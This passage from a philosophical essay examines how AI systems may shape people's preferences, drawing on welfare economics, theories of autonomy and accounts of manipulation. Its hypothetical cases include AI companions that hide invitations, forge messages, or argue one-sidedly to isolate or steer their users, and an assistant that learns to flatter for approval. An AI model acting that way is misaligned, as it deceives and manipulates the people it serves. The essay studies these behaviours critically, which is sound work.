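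It also matters who narrowed Maurice's options, though less for his well-being than for what others can say to him. If his friends' deaths had been the only cause, nobody could restore what he lost, and learning to enjoy the companion might be the best thing he could do. But the council also narrowed his options by cutting the bus. Although it didn't mean to change his tastes, it can't cite his contentment as a reason not to restore the bus, because the cut helped to produce that contentment.

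Suppose that the companion also manages Maurice's messages. It has learned that he talks to it less after seeing the choir, so it stops passing on the choir's invitations. Its maker would be creating the need that its product meets, like Galbraith's doctor, who filled hospital beds by knocking people down. Maurice would have a complaint against the company that he would not have if bad luck had isolated him, even if he ended up equally content. A company that had nothing to do with his isolation has only added an option, but it still earns more if he stays isolated. A council may also find it easier to cut a bus service when lonely residents have a companion to talk to.

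Narrowing someone's options differs from persuading him. If a companion argued against the choir, Maurice could answer its arguments, and the choir would still be there for him to return to. A companion that hides invitations need not mention the choir, so checking its statements for accuracy would reveal nothing wrong. The remedy for misleading persuasion is to correct what the person has heard, but Maurice could know all the facts about his situation and still have adapted to it. Someone has to give him the option back to find out whether he has. Persuasion can also narrow his options. If the companion talks him out of going often enough, the choir may stop inviting him, and he will then adapt to its absence.

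### Welfare economics with changing preferences

Economists usually judge outcomes by people's preferences, so an AI that changes those preferences creates a problem for them too. The *first welfare theorem* says that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches a *Pareto-efficient* outcome, in which nobody can become better off without making somebody else worse off. The conditions include complete markets and buyers and sellers who take prices as given. The theorem also takes people's preferences as given.

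Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem for an economy with advanced AI and makes this last condition explicit. One of the new version's seven assumptions is that nobody can manipulate another's autonomy, beliefs or preference formation unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it. Perrier imagines a firm that sells a cheap service and also uses technology to shape what its customers want. The market for the service may clear, with supply equal to demand, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the result is efficient.

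As Perrier acknowledges, the assumptions are sufficient for efficiency but not necessary, so the outcome could still be efficient when one of them fails. Perrier also states that satisfying an induced preference is worth less than satisfying one the person formed herself, but the model does not prove this. The claim is part of the case for including autonomy in welfare, and someone like Heathwood, who counts a satisfied desire whatever produced it, would reject it. Perrier suggests a corrective price equal to the effect of the manipulation on the person's welfare. Setting that price requires knowing whether to measure her welfare by her preferences before the manipulation or after it.

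The *second welfare theorem* says that, under further conditions, a government can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Perrier's paper on the second theorem (2026) argues that this can fail if an AI changes someone's preferences after the redistribution but before the trade. For example, the council might give Maurice £40 a month, expecting him to spend it on four taxi rides to the choir. Before he does, the AI companion gets him to prefer a £40 subscription. Prices and incomes are as the council planned, but he no longer chooses the taxi rides.

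Perrier proves only that the standard way of supporting the chosen outcome with prices fails, and does not rule out other ways. The proof also does not show that Maurice is worse off, since the subscription is the better purchase by his new preferences. It exempts changes that come from a person's own "admissible learning" or from public information, so applying it requires a distinction between learning and manipulation much like the one Elster tried to draw. Perrier defines manipulation as altering the process that turns a person's experiences into preferences. On a strict reading, this definition may miss the adaptation Elster described, because cutting a bus changes Maurice's experiences but not that process.

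Economists often infer what benefits people from what they choose. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that these choices become weaker evidence of welfare as AI gains more influence over them. A company should therefore never use engagement as its only measure of whether an adaptive AI is good for people. Ruan would judge economic systems by how much they add to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, an approach that draws on Sen and Nussbaum.

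Ruan's argument is conceptual, with no formal model or new data. It gives reason to treat choices as less reliable evidence, but not to disregard them. Ruan responds to the charge of paternalism by arguing that relying on preferences isn't neutral, because it favours whoever already shapes them, and that value judgements are better made openly, where people can contest them. That is a fair point about companies that set engagement targets in private. But people can also contest an official definition of flourishing and lose, and Barnes's objection would then apply to any mistakes in the definition.

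Biased demand can also persist when a person's underlying preferences never change. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) models a consumer who is unsure what she likes and learns by comparing how much she enjoys things with how much she expected to. A provider decides what she gets to try. She discovers her preferences if the experiences are varied enough, but if they are too similar, she learns little from each new one. If Maurice's companion offered him ten personalities, all patient and agreeable, he could learn which he likes best without learning anything about whether he would enjoy a new choir.

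The model assumes that Maurice has true preferences to discover, which is doubtful if his tastes adapt to whatever he has. It also doesn't show that companies restrict what people try in this way. But it includes methods for designing what a consumer encounters without observing her true or estimated preferences. If these methods work, a regulator could widen what Maurice gets to try without first deciding what he really wants.

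## What makes a desire a person's own

Elster discounted the fox's contempt for the grapes because the fox had no say in it. People who dislike an AI's influence often make a similar complaint. They might agree that the man whose assistant forged messages from a swimming club is healthier and happier, and still feel that his love of swimming isn't really his. Philosophers discuss this complaint under the heading of *autonomy*, or self-government. *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* (Stoljar, 2024) gives a common definition, on which a person is autonomous when she acts on motives, reasons or values that are her own. All of a person's desires are her own in the sense that she is the one who has them, so the definition must require something more.

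### Endorsing a desire

The best-known answer comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which compares three addicts who crave the same drug. The first hates his craving and struggles against it, and when he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The second is glad of his craving and wants to keep it. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on. The craving could be equally strong in all three, but only the second addict identifies with it, and on Frankfurt's view this makes it his own.

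To *identify* with a desire, as *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) defines the term, a person must have a higher-order desire for it to lead her to act. Wanting to have the desire is not enough. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can understand them better, but who doesn't want to take any. If he got the craving, he would have what he wanted without identifying with it. The person must also be satisfied with her higher-order desire, meaning that she has no aversion to it at a still higher level.

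This is a *structural* account, because ownership depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that on a strict account of this kind, it doesn't matter where the higher-order attitudes came from or whether they are rational or well informed. If the swimmer is glad to love swimming and glad that this gets him to the pool every morning, his desire is his own, whatever his assistant did to produce it.

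### The regress

One objection to Frankfurt's account is that a higher-order desire is only another desire. Suppose a smoker wants a cigarette and also wants not to want one. On Frankfurt's account, the second desire reflects what she really wants. But her mother may have instilled it, and she may wish she could enjoy a cigarette in peace. We then need a third-order desire to settle whether the second is her own, and a fourth to settle whether the third is. Either the series never ends and none of her desires is ever her own, or it ends with a desire that must get its authority from something other than endorsement.

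The philosopher Gary Watson thought that a person's values, not her second-order desires, determine which desires are her own. But according to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II*, he later acknowledged that people may freely do things they don't think best, because those things are fun or thrilling.

Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to a desire, and he later compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column three times can stop, without being arbitrary, once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. But her confidence is reasonable because the sum has a right answer, which her checks are likely to find. On a structural account, there is no right answer for a smoker to find when she decides which of her desires to endorse.

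More recently, Frankfurt has appealed to *satisfaction*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives. This stops the regress, because an absence needs no further endorsement. However, restlessness can be removed in bad ways, such as by a tranquilliser or an assistant that soothes. If Alice no longer frets about fast food, and doesn't mind that she no longer frets, she is satisfied in Frankfurt's sense.

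### Endorsement that someone else produced

Frankfurt's critics also object that someone could implant the endorsement together with the desire. *Carving a Life From Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) gives the example of a person who did something heinous because recent brainwashing had convinced him it was the best thing to do. Many of us would say that he did not act freely, even if he wholeheartedly wanted to act on his desire to do it.

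The influence can be less dramatic. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) cites Thomas Hill's example of a "deferential wife", who willingly puts her husband's wishes before her own because society has taught her to. She fully endorses her desires, but her endorsement is little evidence that they are her own if the same upbringing produced both. The critics of Arrington's defence of advertising made much the same point about consumers.

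Gerald Dworkin responded by adding a condition about the past. He defined autonomy as "authenticity plus procedural independence". Authenticity is roughly what Frankfurt described, a person's identification with her own motives. Procedural independence means that other people have not interfered with the process of identification in the wrong way, such as by hypnosis, manipulation or subliminal influence. Good teachers and cult leaders both change what people endorse, so this condition requires us to separate influences that improve a person's ability to reflect from those that subvert it, as Dworkin recognised.

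This line is hard to draw without circular reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who try to say which kinds of reasoning undermine autonomy tend to rely on the notion of autonomy they are trying to explain. If we say only that hypnosis is bad because the resulting endorsement isn't the person's own, we haven't explained what makes an endorsement someone's own.

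John Christman tries to avoid the problem by leaving the judgement to the person. The version of his test that Aylsworth used depends on whether she resisted the desire's development or would have done so. In a 2009 version, Christman asks whether she would feel *alienated* from the desire if she reflected on how it arose. To feel alienated is to experience the desire as a constraint and want to disown it. Not feeling alienated is a weaker requirement than endorsement, since a woman may regret how much she cares about her mother's opinion without feeling alienated from that concern.

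Christman's test gives a believable result for many induced desires. Someone who took up running because a friend praised her stamina will probably not feel alienated when she realises this, but she may if she learns that a shoe company wrote the friend's messages. However, the test relies on her reaction, and whoever changed her desire may also have changed how she reacts. Christman therefore requires that her reflection not be the product of influences that prevent her from appreciating the alternatives. We then have to identify those influences, which brings back some of Dworkin's problem.

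### Ann and Beth

In his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele gave the best-known argument for taking history into account. He imagines two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, every day, and loves it. Beth values many other things more than philosophy, and has thought hard about her priorities for years. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to work out which values drive Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Neither woman knows about this.

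When Beth wakes up, her new enthusiasm surprises her. She supposes that her old life had gone stale without her noticing. When she thinks carefully about her values, they all support a life devoted to philosophy, just as Ann's do, and she embraces it. The argument against structural accounts then runs as follows:

1. After the brainwashing, Ann and Beth have the same values, and each endorses them on reflection.
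2. If ownership depended only on how a person's present attitudes fit together, Ann and Beth would own their devotion to philosophy equally.
3. Ann's devotion is her own, but Beth's is not.
4. So ownership doesn't depend only on how a person's present attitudes fit together.

According to Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling*, a number of authors hold that autonomy does not *supervene* on a person's current state of mind, because it also requires independence from controlling influences. This means that two people could differ in autonomy even if their current states of mind were the same.

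Mele's account explains the difference between the two women. Roughly, a value is not a person's own if it came from a process that *bypassed* her capacities for controlling her mental life and she is now unable to shed it. (He makes an exception for someone who arranged the process herself, such as a smoker who hires a hypnotist.) Ann may have got her love of philosophy from a charismatic teacher, but she could have resisted it or changed her mind. Beth had no chance to do either, because the brainwashers bypassed her judgement.

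A defender of the structural account has to deny the third premise. Frankfurt does so, at least about moral responsibility. He accepts that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, she is responsible for what she does afterwards, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. We may still condemn the dean for deceiving Beth and taking away a life she had chosen, and part of our reaction to the story is surely a reaction to him. We can gauge how large a part by imagining that a fever had changed Beth in exactly the same way. It then seems more natural to say that she has become a keen philosopher, and that this is who she now is.

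This reply weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Even in the fever case, something seems wrong on the first morning, when Beth has years of careful thought behind her old priorities and none behind her new ones. Mele can explain this, because the fever bypassed her judgement too. The feeling that the new values aren't hers also fades if we imagine her ten years later, when she has had ample time to tire of philosophy and hasn't. This change fits a historical account better than a structural one, because Beth endorses her values as fully on the first morning as she does ten years later.

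Beth's case is also awkward for Christman. If someone told her what the dean did, she might be delighted, like the man who was glad that the government had pressured him into adopting a child. Christman can disqualify this reaction because the brainwashing produced it. But then whether the desire is her own depends mostly on a judgement about the process, not on how she feels.

### A person with no past

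Historical accounts have their own problem, which is people who have no history. Suppose a freak accident creates an adult woman with exactly Ann's values, abilities and apparent memories. A minute later she sits down to work on a philosophy paper, considers going for a walk instead, and decides to keep writing. Is her devotion to philosophy her own?

If a person's values are her own only when she developed them through her own reflection, the new woman's values are not hers. But it is hard to say what she lacks, since she can reason as well as Ann can and could give up philosophy if she found good reason to. Her values will presumably become her own at some point, but no particular moment seems to mark the change. Ann didn't choose her earliest values either, since a child has to reflect with whatever outlook her genes and family have given her.

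The historical theorist can instead say that the new woman's values are her own. On this view, some histories prevent a person's values from being her own, but no particular history is required. Mele's condition works this way. The accident did not bypass the new woman's capacities, because she had none until it created her. Beth had such capacities, along with values she had worked out for herself, and the brainwashers overrode them.

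This seems the better answer, but it offers little protection to people with the least history. Suppose the dean had built the new woman on purpose, to get more papers written. He would have decided what she cared about as completely as he did for Beth, but without bypassing anything. The case of a girl whose AI companion has shaped her tastes since infancy is similar. Her ability to assess her desires developed under the companion's influence, so it may never have overridden a judgement she was able to make. The same is true of parents and their children, and we don't usually conclude that nobody's tastes are their own. If the companion's influence seems worse than that of parents, the reason must be the kind of relationship the girl had with it.

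### Selves that other people help to make

Relational accounts of autonomy deny that a person exists fully formed before other people influence her. Stoljar reports that early feminist writers were suspicious of autonomy, which they thought promoted a "masculinist" ideal of a person, but relational theorists keep the concept. *The Intercepted Self*, by Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, describes a *relational self*, a continuing process in which someone becomes who she is through dealings with parents, friends, teachers and colleagues. On this view, her preferences come out of that process, so she has no original set that outsiders could contaminate.

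Relationships can also damage a person's ability to govern herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts on which she needs enough self-respect and trust in her own judgement to form a point of view, and other people can prevent her from developing them. This may be what is wrong in the case of the deferential wife. Her husband influences her, as every spouse does, but if she has learned that her judgement counts for little, her agreement with him doesn't express much of a view of her own.

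Some philosophers go further and limit what an autonomous person can value. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts accounts that accept any values a person adopts on her own with accounts that treat certain values, such as ones clearly detrimental to her fulfilment, as a sign that she lacks autonomy. The stricter accounts settle the wife's case, but they conflate whether a value is good for a person with whether it is her own. A man may ruin his health for mountaineering, and his critics can think this foolish without doubting that the choice is his own.

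On a relational account, a desire is not any less a person's own because an AI helped to produce it. An AI that takes a shy man's opinions seriously might even make him more autonomous, by giving him the confidence to express them in company. But Schiller and colleagues point out that a human assistant has a life and a point of view of her own, whereas an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user and responds as if from inside his perspective. Drawing on Sartre, they add that we come to understand ourselves partly by being visible to other people. If a man tells a friend that he is thinking of leaving his family, he may learn something about himself from her expression. He may not get this from an AI companion, which users value partly because it doesn't judge them.

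Schiller and colleagues worry that such systems will *intercept* desires, by predicting or eliciting them before the person has formed them. This could happen in two opposite ways. A system that does better when its user is predictable might keep serving his existing preferences and make it harder for him to realise he wants something different. A system built to hold his attention might instead exploit how changeable he is and keep trying new ways to captivate him.

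The argument is conceptual and is meant as a framework for asking questions. The claim that an assistant has no position of its own needs qualifying, because the company that trained it has interests that may affect what it recommends. That is arguably worse than having no position. When a friend advises a man to buy something, he can ask what she gains from it, but he may not think to ask this about an assistant that seems to be on his side.

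### What recommender systems do to second-order desires

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) combines Frankfurt's idea with a relational one to assess recommender systems. Brown discusses two dimensions of authenticity, or being one's true self. *Volitional alignment* is acting on desires one endorses on reflection. *Self-understanding* is knowing what those desires are, or knowing enough about oneself to form suitable ones. Brown thinks people gain this knowledge from the advice of friends and relatives as well as from introspection.

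He argues that present recommender systems work against alignment by design, because they learn mainly from behaviour. He gives a simplified version of the formula that a social media platform might use to rank posts, where P stands for a predicted probability:

value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

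The negative terms filter out some poor content, but nothing in the formula represents whether the user wants to be someone who watches these things. If she stops at a video for twelve seconds, the system records the same twelve seconds whether she enjoyed it and wants more, thinks such videos are a waste of time, watched this one because she hated it, or looked away from the screen because her husband was talking to her.

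Some evidence suggests that people use these platforms in ways they would not endorse. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which participants could set limits on their screen time that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set binding limits and still had them in the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Many users clearly had a second-order desire that their ordinary behaviour didn't show. This supports Brown's claim for those users, but a system that ignores second-order desires will not always frustrate them, because people are sometimes glad to have seen a video that caught their eye.

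Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle has argued that someone who simply accepts an algorithm's verdict about her own mind is no longer making up her mind for herself. Brown replies that House did not do this, because she answered for herself the question that the recommendations raised.

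Recommendations can also mislead. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim. A recommender system fills her feed with content for conservative Muslim women because of where she lives, but she concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and responds by seeing less of her relatives. Her new desire to avoid them rests on a false belief about herself that an honest explanation of the recommendations would have prevented.

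Brown therefore wants recommender systems to explain their choices and to ask users what they would like to see, perhaps in conversation. He acknowledges that many people ignore the controls they already have, and that someone who sees only what she asks for may never see anything that makes her question herself. He does not discuss another difficulty. If a feed can shape what people want, it can also shape what they want to want. Someone who has watched hundreds of videos about life in a converted van may tell the system that she has always longed to live on the road. If the system then showed her more of these videos, it would satisfy a second-order desire that it helped to create, and it would be hard to tell whether the feed had revealed her longing or produced it.

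### Putting autonomy at risk

It may be impossible to establish whether a particular desire is someone's own. Graff, writing in the journal *Moral Philosophy and Politics*, argues that we can criticise a platform without establishing this. He describes a woman who has decided to spend her evenings learning French. One night her social media feed shows her photographs of friends at parties, which make her feel that her life is dull. It then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two, although she only vaguely likes the band. The algorithm had learned that users like her tend to click on such an advertisement after seeing such photographs.

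Graff holds that an autonomous person must act for good reasons often enough and make decisions that cohere with her broader commitments and plans. Going to the concert may meet the first requirement, since enjoying an evening with a friend is a good reason to go, but it fits badly with her plan to learn French. One lost evening hardly matters, but if this happens whenever she logs on, how she spends her evenings will no longer reflect anything she decided. She may eventually doubt whether she was ever interested in languages.

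The argument about curation then has four steps:

1. Companies train curation algorithms to maximise things like clicks and time spent, whether or not users act for good reasons or keep to their commitments.
2. These algorithms can detect moods that make people easier to influence, and can also bring those moods about.
3. So the companies can predict that their algorithms put users' autonomy at risk.
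4. It is wrong, other things being equal, to expose people to such a risk when one could avoid doing so.

On this *autonomy-risk view*, the wrong is a kind of negligence. A landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos wrongs them even if he means no harm and none of them falls ill. This is useful for judging AI systems, because a company may be responsible for what its system does to people although nobody intended it. (Whether we should also call the influence manipulation is a separate matter, which Graff leaves open.)

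The second premise has some support. According to a Facebook document leaked in 2017, the company could work out from teenagers' online activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. But the premise lacks the kind of evidence we have for asbestos, which we know is dangerous because researchers have counted the people it made ill. Graff offers his examples as illustrations, leaves a full review of the evidence to later work, and reports that findings on social media and self-esteem are inconclusive.

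The requirement of coherence is also open to question, because a person can govern herself while abandoning her plans or acting out of character, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The woman might decide she would rather see her friends than learn French, and Graff agrees that autonomous people revise their commitments. But someone who sees only that she has stopped her French lessons can't tell whether she changed her mind or the feed wore her down.

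### One desire, several verdicts

Tomas's situation is a good test of these accounts. His assistant spent weeks making a one-sided case for solitude, and everything it told him was true. Suppose he now lives alone, wants solitude for its own sake, and is glad that he wants it.

| Account | What matters | Is the desire his own? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether he endorses it without resistance | Yes |
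| Dworkin | Whether the influence subverted his reflection | Probably not |
| Christman | Whether he would feel alienated from it on learning how it arose | It depends on his reaction |
| Mele | Whether the influence bypassed his control over his mental life | Probably |
| Relational | Whether his relationships support his trust in his own judgement | Doubtful |
| Brown | Whether he endorses it and understands himself | Yes in one respect, doubtful in the other |
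| Graff | Whether the assistant put his autonomy at risk | No direct verdict, but the influence was probably wrong |

Dworkin and Mele both consider how a desire was formed, but their accounts differ here because the assistant used arguments. Tomas could have questioned them or telephoned a friend, so the assistant did not bypass his judgement as the dean bypassed Beth's. But it did choose the material he had to judge with. If the assistant had implanted the same desire overnight, Mele's verdict would change but Frankfurt's would not. Most influence from a conversational AI will resemble the weeks of argument more than the overnight change, so an account in which only bypassing is objectionable will leave out much of it.

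Relational theorists would point out that living alone separates Tomas from the people who might have challenged his desire to do so. If he had acquired a taste for chess in the same way, he would still have friends who could question it. Once he lives alone, the assistant may be the only one he consults about whether it suits him. This doesn't prove that the desire isn't his, but it makes his continuing endorsement weaker evidence that it is than if he still heard other opinions.

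Frankfurt's account is the least useful for judging an AI that can influence endorsement, because the more thorough the influence, the more easily the resulting desire passes the test. Christman's seems more promising, and it may be easier to apply to an AI than to an upbringing. Nobody can reconstruct everything that led a woman to care about her mother's opinion, but an assistant's conversations can leave a complete record. An independent person could show Tomas the weeks of argument alongside the facts that the assistant left out. If he objected to how he had been persuaded, that would be good evidence that the desire was not his own. A lack of objection would be weaker evidence that it was, because those weeks may also have made him less likely to object.

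## Telling legitimate influence from manipulation

One can object to how an assistant changed a man's desires without first deciding whether the new desires are his own. The researcher Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on AI alignment, that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. In her view, a change's legitimacy depends on how it comes about, not on which values the person ends up with. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. For example, a government that won a fair election can be legitimate even if its policies are bad.

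### Three people who come to love jazz

Daniel goes to a jazz concert with a friend and falls asleep. He suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually comes to love the music as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system begins to show them videos about its joys. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, and goes to concerts and reads books about jazz.

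Daniel, Elsa and Finley all end up loving jazz, so the merits of the music can't explain why Elsa's change is troubling and Daniel's isn't. Ammann proposes that the difference is *self-determination*, the extent to which a person directs the change and can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have chosen freely to attend her first meeting, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to leave. Ammann finds Finley's case ambiguous. Finley was not looking for anything in jazz, the platform's commercial interests influenced what it recommended, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app.

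Ammann offers this criterion as a starting point and wants to test it against parenting and education. It seems too strict to require that people direct every legitimate change themselves. A woman who moves to the coast for a job may come to love the sea without trying to, and nothing about that is suspicious. For the change to be legitimate, it seems enough that she could have stayed away from the beach.

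The ability to stop isn't always necessary either. A reader of Ammann's posts compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Someone might want to cross and later be glad she did, even though she couldn't have turned back in the middle. Becoming a parent is somewhat similar. Ammann saw the force of the example, and she accepts that her standard would rule out some changes many people would welcome. For instance, it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that was legitimate for each person. She thinks abandoning the standard would risk something much worse.

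A harder problem is that people use their ability to stop only if they want to. Alice could have ended any conversation with her assistant, and Tomas could have called a friend. If an influence first removes the wish to stop, the ability remains but is useless. Ammann could reply that being able to correct a change includes being able to respond to reasons for correcting it. Elsa would then lack the ability even if the cult left its doors unlocked, because no reason for leaving would move her any more. That seems right, but it makes the criterion harder to apply, because checking whether a user could still take seriously a reason for switching an app off is much harder than checking whether the app has an off switch.

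### Keeping people as they are

An AI can also prevent a change that would have been legitimate. Ammann imagines George, who asks his AI assistant which hobby to take up or community to join. If the assistant picks whatever best fits the values he already has, or whatever makes him more predictable, he is less likely to encounter anything that would change him.

Ammann argues that George can have grounds for complaint even though he likes the suggestions he gets, because obstructing legitimate change can restrict people's freedom. She considers both freedom from other people's arbitrary power and freedom to determine the shape of one's own life. A society that arbitrarily stopped its members from taking up new pursuits would violate both, even if they all got what they already wanted. She also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty. People have often been wrong about what is valuable,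 so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

The obstruction can happen without anyone intending it. Ammann adapts an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, *value collapse*, which begins when people express a value as a number. For example, a university that cares about learning might start to track students' average grades. Values guide attention, and a precise measure focuses it on what is measured, so students and teachers look harder at whatever raises grades. They notice less of what grades leave out, such as curiosity, which makes them less likely to realise that the measure is incomplete.

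AI could make this worse by applying a measure more consistently than people do. Suppose a firm uses an AI to sort job applications by its existing criteria. A human recruiter might meet an odd candidate and realise that the firm had been looking for the wrong thing. Because the AI is better at picking out candidates who meet the criteria, it is more likely to reject the odd one.

This mechanism is plausible, but its effect has not been measured. Ammann acknowledges that numbers are useful, since it would be hard to compare a student's work in history and mathematics without grades, and that making a value explicit does not always narrow attention. Another reader objected to the whole idea of legitimate change in values, arguing that people don't want to change the values they hold for their own sake, and that only their ideas about how to realise those values should develop. That is hard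 to believe of Daniel, who doesn't seem to love jazz as a means to anything. But even if the reader is right, George would need to try unfamiliar things to find out which served his deeper values.

An assistant therefore can't make itself safe by never introducing people to anything that might change them. It needs a way to distinguish influence like that of the friend who took Daniel to a concert from influence like that of the cult Elsa joined.

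### What makes an influence manipulative

People usually call the bad kind of influence manipulation. Philosophers often place it between rational persuasion and coercion, but some influences between the two are harmless. A man who wears a good suit to a job interview is not giving the interviewer an argument or forcing her to do anything, but few people would say he is manipulating her.

One common suggestion is that manipulation *bypasses reason*. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking about it would be a clear example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a dilemma for this account. If an influence counts as manipulation only when it avoids deliberation completely, then guilt trips don't count, because they give their targets plenty to think about. If any non-rational influence counts, then a graphic warning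 about smoking is manipulative, and so is asking a child how she would feel if someone took her toy. We could treat some appeals to emotion as rational, but deciding which ones is close to the original question. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds the example of people believing most of what trustworthy sources tell them without deliberating, even though nobody has manipulated them.

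The account also fails for persuasion by true but selected facts, since Tomas's assistant relied on his reasoning rather than bypassing it. The philosopher Massimo Renzo treats this as a general feature of manipulation, arguing that a manipulator exploits the target's ability to respond to reasons in order to make her respond badly. This fits Tomas's case well. It also fits the man whose assistant forged messages from a swimming club, since he reasoned sensibly from what he read. But Renzo has to specify which reasons count. Someone who thinks that only a person's existing desires give him reasons will judge Tomas's case differently from someone who thinks that friendship is worth wanting whatever he already desires.

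Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* as *hidden influence*, which means intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. If she knows about an influence, she can allow for it when she decides. They therefore think nutrition labels are not manipulative, but that putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is. They add that placing food this way may be justified if it does enough good.

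This account can explain what is wrong in Tomas's case. He saw every fact the assistant gave him but could not see what it had left out, and he may have judged solitude by the examples that came most easily to mind. Cases where the influence isn't hidden are more difficult. Buyers who smell fresh biscuits at a house viewing may know why the estate agent baked them and still find the house more homely. Some companies make a subscription so tedious to cancel that customers give up, even though they can see what is happening. A teenager who nags her parents for a phone hides nothing either.

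Susser and colleagues reply that someone who openly tries to make another person feel guilty has usually tried covertly and failed. That may be true of many guilt trips, but not of a child's nagging, which often works because the parents know it won't stop. Klenk also objects on practical grounds that if manipulation ends once the target notices it, the natural remedy is to teach people to notice it, which puts the burden on them rather than on whoever is influencing them.

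Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to things that matter less. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. Noggle's account is probably the best of the four at explaining how true statements can manipulate, because it covers attention as well as belief. In Tomas's case, the assistant kept his attention on evenings when his friends had bored him and away from the night one of them sat with him in hospital.

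Emotional blackmail is a counterexample to Noggle's earlier account. Suppose a man tells his sister that he will stop speaking to her unless she lends him money. He means it, she believes him, and her distress is appropriate. Noggle has since broadened his account to cover mistakes in general, and argues that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement. But the sister may judge that keeping her brother is worth the money. If so, she makes no mistake, yet it still seems natural to say that he manipulated her.

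Noggle's account also depends on whose ideals we use. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a version in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the *manipulator* thinks the norms are. In that version, a cult leader who sincerely believes that everyone should be terrified of the outside world is not manipulating Elsa by terrifying her. If we use the correct ideals instead, we need to know which final desires are faulty, and Hume and his opponents disagree about that.

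### Influence that nobody intended

On Noggle's original account, a manipulator has to be trying to lead someone astray. That condition is hard to apply to cases like Alice's, where the assistant may have learned to soothe her without anyone wanting it to. Klenk gives the example of a website owner who uses software to automatically test different designs and install whichever sells most. The winning design may contain a trick that pressures or misleads customers, even though the owner never asked for one.

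Klenk therefore defines manipulation in terms of *indifference*. A manipulator aims to influence someone, but chooses his method for something other than its ability to reveal reasons to her. The website owner manipulates his customers because he doesn't care how the design gets them to buy. We can apply the same test to a machine by asking what its method is for. If a system shows Finley another jazz video because this keeps Finley watching, it is functioning manipulatively. On this account, Tomas's assistant was manipulative if it chose its facts because they would persuade him, but not if it honestly misjudged which facts were relevant.

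This account is useful for thinking about AI, but it counts too much as manipulation. A man wears a suit to a job interview because it works, not because it gives the interviewer a reason to hire him. A friend who tells jokes to calm a nervous passenger on a plane also chooses a method for its effect. Klenk acknowledges a risk that all generative AI would count as manipulative, which would make the word useless for separating its legitimate uses from its illegitimate ones.

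He suggests comparing what a system says with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A large difference would be a sign of manipulation. Tomas's assistant would do badly on this comparison, because an adviser trying to show him the reasons on both sides would have mentioned the hermits who gave up. But the comparison and the definition can give different results. Suppose developers train an assistant only to win approval, and it learns that sound, balanced advice wins the most. It is still manipulating its users under the definition, because it gives them good reasons only when those work, but it does nothing wrong by the comparison. Alice would have no complaint about the advice itself, though she might worry about what the assistant would say if flattery began to win more approval.

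### Facts that someone has to select

One might defend Tomas's assistant by saying that every answer has to leave something out. A surgeon, for example, has to describe a risk as either a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death, and if she gives both, she has to say one first. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear the survival rate.

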